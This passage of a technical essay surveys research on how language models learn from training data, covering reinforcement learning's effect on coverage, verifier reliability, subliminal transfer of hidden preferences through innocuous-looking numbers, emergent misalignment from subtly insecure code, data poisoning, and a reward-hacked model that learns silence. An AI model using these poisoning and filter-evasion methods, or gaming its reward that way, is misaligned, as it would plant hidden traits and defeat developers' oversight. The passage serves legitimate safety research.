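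Yue and colleagues also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Their direct evidence covers only two competition problems. They measured perplexity on these and found that the trained model's answers were among those the base model was most likely to produce.

Strictly speaking, a language model's support already includes all text, so the model cannot leave it. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore use "empirical support", the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs. Its developers presented it as evidence that this training can extend a model's abilities. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ProRL paper argued that earlier experiments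 covered too few kinds of task and stopped training too soon.

Wu and colleagues gave a ProRL model and its base model between about 1,000 and 16,000 attempts at most questions. The results for the second version of ProRL were:

| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model did not | 48 | 793 |

ProRL therefore had a net loss of coverage, losing more than three times as many questions as it gained. The base model had already solved three-quarters of the questions, so there were far more to lose than to gain. ProRL lost 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had failed.

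Every other model in the study lost more questions than it gained, but some of the differences were small. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 16 questions and lost 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Starting from the same base model and dataset, ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions kept more variety than reinforcement learning with DAPO. Fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On the Minerva test, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (41% to 36%) but lower with 256 (55% to 67%). The base model scored 63% with 256 attempts, so DAPO had reduced coverage and fine-tuning had increased it.

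*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce something new. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved them all. The 12,800 earlier failures suggest that its average chance of success per attempt had been less than about one in 4,000, though they don't prove it was zero.

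*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. More problems became unsolvable, which hid the gain in the overall score. When the researchers limited training updates to problems the model initially could not solve, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. This suggests that developers can reduce the loss of solvable problems by training less on those the model already solves.

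*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that new abilities can arise when a model gets better at simple steps and then combines them. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete all five once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 59% of the time. The complete solution is new in practice, although the base model could already do every step.

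The theory is also compatible with both views. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a result that reinforcement learning often needs a base model with good coverage of the desired answers. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that coverage can both shrink and expand in a two-stage process, but leaves open which base models favour expansion and how much coverage can expand.

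The evidence therefore suggests that common training methods lose rare solutions more often than they find them, and that a developer who measures only single-attempt accuracy will miss the loss. It doesn't show that training can never reach solutions the base model couldn't already produce.

### How good does a verifier have to be?

The most direct way to keep solution C and reject D is to check whether each is correct, however unusual it looks. But base rates matter for verifiers as much as for distance filters. If unfamiliar solutions are correct less often, a larger share of the ones a verifier accepts will be wrong, even if its error rates stay the same. A verifier that is good enough for familiar solutions may therefore be far too weak for unfamiliar ones.

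Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 60% of familiar solutions are correct, 96% of those it accepts will be correct. If only 1% of very unfamiliar solutions are correct, 15% of those it accepts will be. To raise this to 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about 1 in 1,000 of the wrong solutions.

A developer can use a distance score to decide how thoroughly to check each sample, without using it to reject any. Familiar samples could get an ordinary answer check, and samples far from the corpus could also get a slower one, such as a formal proof or an expert review. Correct but unusual solutions would take more work to check, but they could still enter the training data.

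Repeated attempts also give a verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 8,192 bad answers will pass is 56%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such rare errors could affect their counts. In a self-training loop, if the model fails every other attempt at a problem, a wrongly accepted answer would be the only solution to that problem available for training.

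A check of final answers can accept a solution that reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning. In the sample that Yue and colleagues read by hand, one of the six hardest competition problems that the base model appeared to solve had no valid solution. The rate could be much higher for questions with only a few possible answers.

### Correct solutions that the model could reach

A correct solution may still be too unfamiliar to learn from easily. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, developed a method that checks correctness first and then uses distance to choose among the correct solutions. A strong model acts as the teacher and a smaller one as the student:

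1. The student attempts each problem five times, and the method keeps problems with at least one wrong answer.
2. The teacher sees one of the student's wrong attempts and writes five corrections. Its instructions depend on whether the student usually makes the same mistake, makes a variety of mistakes or fails only occasionally.
3. The method discards corrections with the wrong final answer.
4. It selects the remaining correction whose first eight sentences after the student's mistake have the highest average log-probability under the student.

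The eight-sentence limit matters because, in an average over the whole solution, a long, easy ending can hide a difficult change of direction. Suppose one correction averages −1.0 per token over its first 100 tokens and −0.1 over the next 300, while another averages −0.4 and −0.35 over the same stretches. The first looks easier over the whole solution, where it averages −0.325 and the second averages −0.363. But the second is much easier for the student to follow over the first 100 tokens.

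The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. Each row uses one correct solution per training problem.

| Choice of solution | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own solution, written without seeing the student's mistake | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| A random correct correction | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| The most reachable correction | 79.0% | 80.0% |

Choosing corrections at random is the important comparison because it uses the same sets of corrections and the same answer check. Choosing by reachability instead added 2.4 points for one student and 1.0 for the other. Scoring the whole correction rather than its opening gave 77.3% accuracy with Llama. Tailoring the teacher's instructions to the kind of mistake had a larger effect, since accuracy fell to 72.9% when the teacher used the same instructions for every kind.

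On the harder MATH problems, Zhu and colleagues got worse results than LEMMA, an earlier method of correcting mistakes. The answer check may have left too few good corrections for difficult problems. If the teacher cannot solve a problem, their method drops it, so the student learns nothing from the problems where a discovery would be most valuable.

The selection rule always picks the most familiar correct option, so by itself it would reduce variety. New material comes from the other steps, which select problems the student gets wrong and use help from a stronger model. Without an answer check, the rule could easily pick a plausible mistake.

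Wu and colleagues provide some independent support for concentrating on solutions within the model's reach. They measured the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's solutions under ProRL's base model. On one set of olympiad problems, perplexity averaged 1.65 for problems that ProRL had newly learned to solve, but 5.98 for problems that both ProRL and its base model failed. The comparison involves only a handful of newly solved problems, and the problems that both models failed may simply have been harder.

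Zhu and colleagues describe a related measure, the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, for finding reasoning that is informative but still close to what the student might write. It combines each token's surprise with its rank among the possible tokens. A token with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 whether it ranks second or fortieth, so including rank distinguishes these cases. Like FROST's middle band, the measure is meant to select samples that are useful without being too extreme, but it does not establish that they are true.

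### Solutions from outside the model

If the model never produces solution C, a person or another model can supply it. The fine-tuning results above suggest that this can widen coverage. Yue and colleagues found the same: a base model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than the original base model at every number of attempts they tested.

How much the model learns from an outside solution depends on how heavily training weights the tokens to which the model gives low probability. Ordinary fine-tuning gives these tokens almost the largest possible gradient, but reinforcement learning can give them almost none. If the outside author was certain of a token to which the model gives probability p, the importance ratio is p, which reduces the gradient from 1 − p to p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, the gradient falls from 0.999 to about 0.001, so the model barely learns the new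 idea.

Replacing the ratio p with p/(p + 0.1) is a compromise:

| Token's probability | Fine-tuning | Ratio p | Ratio p/(p + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The figures are gradient sizes on the token's logit when the advantage is 1. With the adjusted ratio, the rare token's gradient is about ten times as large as with the plain ratio, but still far below its level in fine-tuning. Stepping-stone rewriting is another option, because it makes the surprising token more probable before training begins.

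Neither method distinguishes discoveries from errors. Giving more weight to improbable tokens would help the model learn the error in solution D as much as the discovery in solution C, so it is safe only after a check has removed D. If no check exists, the developer has to rely on the solution's source. A solution's coming from a trusted expert is a better reason to accept it than its probability.

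### Rewarding what the model can still learn

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tried to find useful new data without a verifier. Epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One estimate is the area between the learner's training loss curve and its final loss.

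Suppose we measure loss over four equal blocks of training:

| Data | Loss in each block | Sum of the gaps from the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Random noise | 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 0 |
| Structured text | 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 3.2 | 3.2 |

The learner gains little from repetition after the first block and nothing from noise, even though noise would rank as the most novel of the three by perplexity alone.

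Su and colleagues used this idea to train one copy of GPT-2, the generator, to write data for another, the learner. After each round of training on new text, the generator's reward was the drop in the learner's loss on *all* the text the generator had written so far.

They compared the reward with two simpler ones. When they rewarded low perplexity, the generator became repetitive, with 47% of its four-word sequences repeated within a sample, compared with 3% in real text. When they rewarded learning on the current batch alone, the generator moved towards noise, and its samples had a perplexity of 170, compared with 58 for the epiplexity version and 25 for real text. Measuring progress on the earlier text as well evidently made the reward harder to exploit.

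The benefits for the learner are less clear. Its average score on seven language tasks rose from 73.9 to 76.7 after further training on those tasks, but text from an ordinary, unchanging GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0. Su and colleagues say the differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs. Synthetic text from every generator also made the learner worse at predicting real text. Perplexity on web text rose from 24.7 to 27.4 with the epiplexity reward, slightly more than with the unchanging generator. Mixing synthetic and real text gave better task scores than using either alone.

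They also used epiplexity to choose among sources of real text by predicting which source a model would learn most from. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.8% for an existing selection method and 42.2% without selection. Because the text was human-written, the method had less opportunity to create false material.

Selecting data by epiplexity can exclude repetition and noise, but not learnable falsehoods. A thousand consistent articles about an imaginary war could teach a model as much structure as articles about a real one. For the same reason, the mistaken polygon method in solution D could receive a high reward if the model had not yet learned it.

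### What each rule keeps

The handshake solutions show how these rules differ. The table is for a model that has learned the methods in A and B but not the one in C and D.

| Rule | With an answer key | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity below 2 | A and B | A and B |
| Perplexity from 2 to 8 | C and D | C and D |
| Answer check | A and C | Unavailable |
| Answer check, then the most reachable solution | A | Whichever of A and B is more probable |
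| Answer check, then extra weight for improbable tokens | A and C, with more influence for C | All four, with more influence for C and D |
| Lp-Reg | Rewards A and C, and may protect rare words in D | Unavailable |
| Epiplexity | Probably C and D | Probably C and D |

If the model had written only solutions B, C and D, the most reachable would be C, so the choice of problems and candidates matters as much as the final selection rule.

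A majority vote is a poor replacement for the answer key. If 90 is the model's most common answer, the vote keeps only B and discards both correct solutions. Checking whether two different methods agree would be better, since A and C both give 45 while B and D give different answers. But two methods can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a proof.

Essays, journalism and poetry may have no answer to check, but a developer can still have people read a random sample of what a filter rejects. If they read 300 rejected texts and find none worth keeping, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are good. If they find 60, about a fifth of what the filter rejects is good writing, and the readers can see whose it is.

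## Can a sample that looks ordinary be unsafe to learn from?

A developer can also have people read a random sample of what a filter accepts. But some training data is harmful in ways that no reader could detect, and an ordinary distance score could miss it too.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. A second copy of the model, trained only on those numbers, also came to prefer owls.

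### A preference hidden in numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models and described each step:

1. A model called the teacher receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues thousands of number sequences.
2. A filter discards every continuation that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
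3. The student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the rest.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

In the original study, according to Nature Asia, student models named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Numbers from a misaligned teacher that gave malicious answers also made students give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A critic quoted in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* suspected that other meaningful references remained. Alex Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from.

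Small changes in frequency can be obvious across many samples even when they are invisible in any one of them. If the instruction raises one number's share from 1% to 2%, a continuation of ten numbers contains it 18% of the time instead of 10%, so its presence in one continuation is very weak evidence of the instruction. In 10,000 continuations, the number appears about 2,000 times instead of 1,000, a gap of more than 30 standard deviations.

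*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether such frequencies are enough to produce the effect. It replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random ones drawn at the teacher's frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Comparing frequencies could therefore reveal some hidden preferences but miss others, and it requires clean output from the same model.

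Normal prose can also pass a preference to a model trained on it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases of existing text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it.

Training can transfer a preference to a model even when no new text is generated. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, studied logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing dataset of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It scores each pair of answers by how much an instruction such as "You love owls" raises a model's log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. If the difference is 0.7 without the instruction and 1.2 with it, the pair scores 0.5. Student models trained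 on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference described in the instruction. Every pair comes from the original dataset, so a filter that checks whether each sample belongs to that trusted dataset would accept them all.

### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. They theorize that if two models start with the same weights, training one on the other's output moves it in a similar direction, whatever the output is about.

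Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a more specific explanation. A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers called activations. The instruction to love owls changes these activations by roughly the same amount each time. The average change is called a steering vector, and adding it to the activations has much the same effect as the instruction. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

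The vector makes owls more likely, but it also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same base model can learn to reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, and it then also acquires the preference for owls. This works less well in a different model, where the corresponding vector affects numbers differently. For example, steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen wrote with the same trait.

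A single steering vector cannot explain every case. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred the ability to count letters, raising a student's accuracy to 59.8%. The best steering vector raised it only from 27.3% to 48.8%.

Tang and colleagues also found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They trained many students with different settings and counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

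| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most gains between different models were tiny, but one reached 61 points. These models were small and not trained as chat assistants, so the rates may not apply to commercial systems. Still, using another developer's model as the teacher probably reduces the risk without eliminating it. Self-training lacks this protection, because the teacher is normally the student itself or an earlier version of it.

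### When small updates make the effect stronger

Limiting how far a model moves can reduce forgetting, but Feng and colleagues found that it can also make subliminal learning much stronger. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time and a rank-1 student 87% of the time.

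Other restrictions had similar effects. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty on large weights it acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student. In the experiment with selected answer pairs, a stronger penalty on KL divergence from the original model also increased transfer. Adding more unique sequences strengthened the effect, but repeating the same ones did not.

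Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple changes, and that the hidden preference may be a simple way to account for many slightly unusual sequences at once. They chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting, so the figures show how strong the effect can become, not how often it occurs by accident.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA and was strongest at intermediate ranks. But Feng and colleagues found that it declined steadily as rank increased when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. Tang and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a small model, which is further evidence that LoRA is not essential.

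A developer who tests the student for one trait under one prompt could easily miss the preference. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but only 0.9% with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. Zhao and Zhong (2026) report in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

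*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* therefore recommends recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents subliminal transfer without reducing task performance. The paper's tests used datasets with deliberately hidden traits, so it is less clear how well the method would find accidental ones.

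### Narrow flaws with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The flaw is in the text of these training samples, but it can be very hard to see.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should accept only a company's web addresses but checks them against the pattern `https://[\w-]+.mycompany.com`. A dot in such a pattern matches any character unless a backslash precedes it, so the program also accepts evil-mycompany.com, which an attacker could register. The missing backslash has little effect on the program's perplexity, and the program passes any test that uses only genuine company addresses.

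The size of the effect depends on the model, the data and the training method. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a fine-tuned model gave broadly misaligned answers 27.5% of the time when the researchers removed random directions from its activations throughout training. When they removed directions associated with a misaligned persona instead, the rate was 0.0%.

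Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that unsafe behaviour on one subject can predict how far it spreads to another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured the share of unsafe answers on those subjects and others. The rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

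where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. For instance, 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.7, an unsafe rate of 10% on medical questions predicts 8% on the other subject, 50% predicts 31% and 90% predicts 65%.

Each pair of subjects had its own line, which stayed roughly the same across models and training settings. The lines fit closely, with R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for excessive flattery.

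Changing the LoRA rank or weight penalty mostly reduced the spread of the unsafe behaviour only when the models also learned less of it. Training only the last three layers reduced how much the behaviour spread for a given amount learned. This could help a developer limit the spread of an undetected flaw, but the model would still learn the flaw on the training subject.

Li and colleagues found that a distance score can predict where the harm will appear. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test question's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a question was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The original models showed almost no such relationship. The correlation is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the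 best layer for each model and averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time.

The distance score uses only the training prompts, so it would be the same for a dataset with good answers to the same questions. It can show which questions to test after training on suspect data, but not whether the data is suspect.

Harmful samples can affect a model even when they make up little of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a small, nearly constant number of malicious documents could affect models of different sizes (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

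### Close to an imitator, far from people

A limit on distance can also fail because of the reference model. Reinforcement learning often penalises KL divergence from a base model trained to imitate human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty keeps the trained model close to the imitator but not necessarily to the people it imitates.

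Suppose people never take a certain action in a situation the imitator has not seen. The imitator gives the action a probability of 1%, and a model trained for reward then takes it every time.

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| People from the imitator | ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 |
| Trained model from the imitator | ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 |
| Trained model from people | Infinite |

The imitator scores very well on the usual measure, and the trained model is within 5 nats of it, yet the trained model does something people never do. The limit on selection discussed earlier has the same weakness if selection starts from the imitator's behaviour instead of people's.

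Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour, each written as a program, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. A trained model can therefore switch to reward-seeking after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits.

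If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the switch a weight of about one in a million, and the penalty would be 13.9 nats. The penalty does not depend directly on how much human data the imitator has or how long the new behaviour lasts. More data helps only by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, and this happens extremely slowly.

The theorem does not show that a limit of 14 nats is unsafe in practice. A program that pursues reward effectively could be hundreds or thousands of bits longer, and real language models are not ideal imitators. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while an unchanged copy wrote the pupil's. They based the reward on how positive the pupil's replies sounded and capped the total KL divergence for the conversation at 10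 or 20 nats.

With the larger KL limit of 20 nats, the trained model learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, the base model also assigned a higher probability to silence, so further silent turns added little. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85% with the 10-nat version.

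A limit of 10 nats on total KL divergence still allows a behaviour to become certain if the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,026 human conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly ignored the pupil, although they did not check the training data. Longer conversations with the same total limit had a lower average KL divergence per token, but the teacher was silent at least as often, so a low average can hide a drastic change in behaviour.

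They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 0.3 and action B 0.7, while another gives A 0 and B 1. The lowest values are 0 for A and 0.7 for B, so the imitator takes B with probability 0.7 and asks a person for help with probability 0.3.

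If one of the models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. The ideal version requires too much computation to build, and an ensemble of ordinary models might share a mistake. Using the imitator as a data filter would also send many valid discoveries to human reviewers, because the models are likely to disagree about those discoveries.

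### Movement along one trait

*Persona Vectors* (2025) proposed a score for how training data differs from a model's own answers on one trait. To find the direction for "evil", for example, researchers average the model's activations under instructions to be evil and, separately, under instructions to be kind. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, v.

For a prompt x with training answer y, the model also writes its own answer y′. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the projection difference as

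v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where a(x, y) is the model's activation for the prompt and answer. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the first of which measures evil, so v is (1, 0):

| Training answer | Its activation | Model's own answer | Ordinary distance | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual but valid proof | (1, 12) | (1, 2) | 10 | 0 |
| Subtly harmful advice | (4, 2) | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 |

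A cut-off of 5 on ordinary distance rejects the proof and keeps the advice. A cut-off of 1 on the projection difference does the reverse, because it measures movement only in the direction that matters.

Kowal and colleagues explain why this should predict the effect of training. An influence function estimates how giving a sample more weight would change the trained model's behaviour, but computing it requires gradients and the curvature of the loss. The projection difference replaces the gradient with the difference between two activations. It also ignores the curvature and how much the training sample and a test prompt rely on the same parameters. That overlap strongly affects interference between texts, so this approximation can discard important information.

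They tested the score on four datasets in which half the samples were harmless and half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Removing the samples with the highest scores and retraining the model substantially reduced its "evil" score. A method that kept the gradients needed more computation but worked best on all four datasets. The projection difference often did about as well as ordinary influence functions, and took 142 seconds per 1,000 samples, compared with 1,161.

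This is more direct evidence than a correlation with unusual text, because it measures behaviour after training. However, harmful samples are much easier to find when they make up half the data than when they make up one in 1,000. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers some encouragement for lower rates, because it found that a "toxic persona" feature in the model's activations rose when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. But that change was across a whole dataset, so it does not show that the feature could identify each bad sample.

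*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that the projection difference can catch samples that language-model content filters miss. But a developer has to name the trait in advance, and a direction that works for one dataset may not work for another. Li and colleagues compared misalignment directions from models trained on different data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

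Subliminal data is likely to be harder to detect this way. Blank and colleagues found that it pushes activations along the trait's direction by a small but consistent amount. If the average projection difference were 0.05 and single samples varied with a standard deviation of 1, no cut-off could usefully separate subliminal samples from ordinary ones. But the average over 10,000 samples would have a standard error of 0.01, so a developer looking for the right trait could detect the shift.

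Projection difference also misses existing traits when the current model wrote the training answer y, because y and y′ then come from the same distribution. Their expected difference is zero, however evil the model already is. Filtering the answers can move the average away from zero, but the score still doesn't measure the traits the model started with. Having the frozen original model write y′ would expose traits that developed during self-training, but not those it already had.
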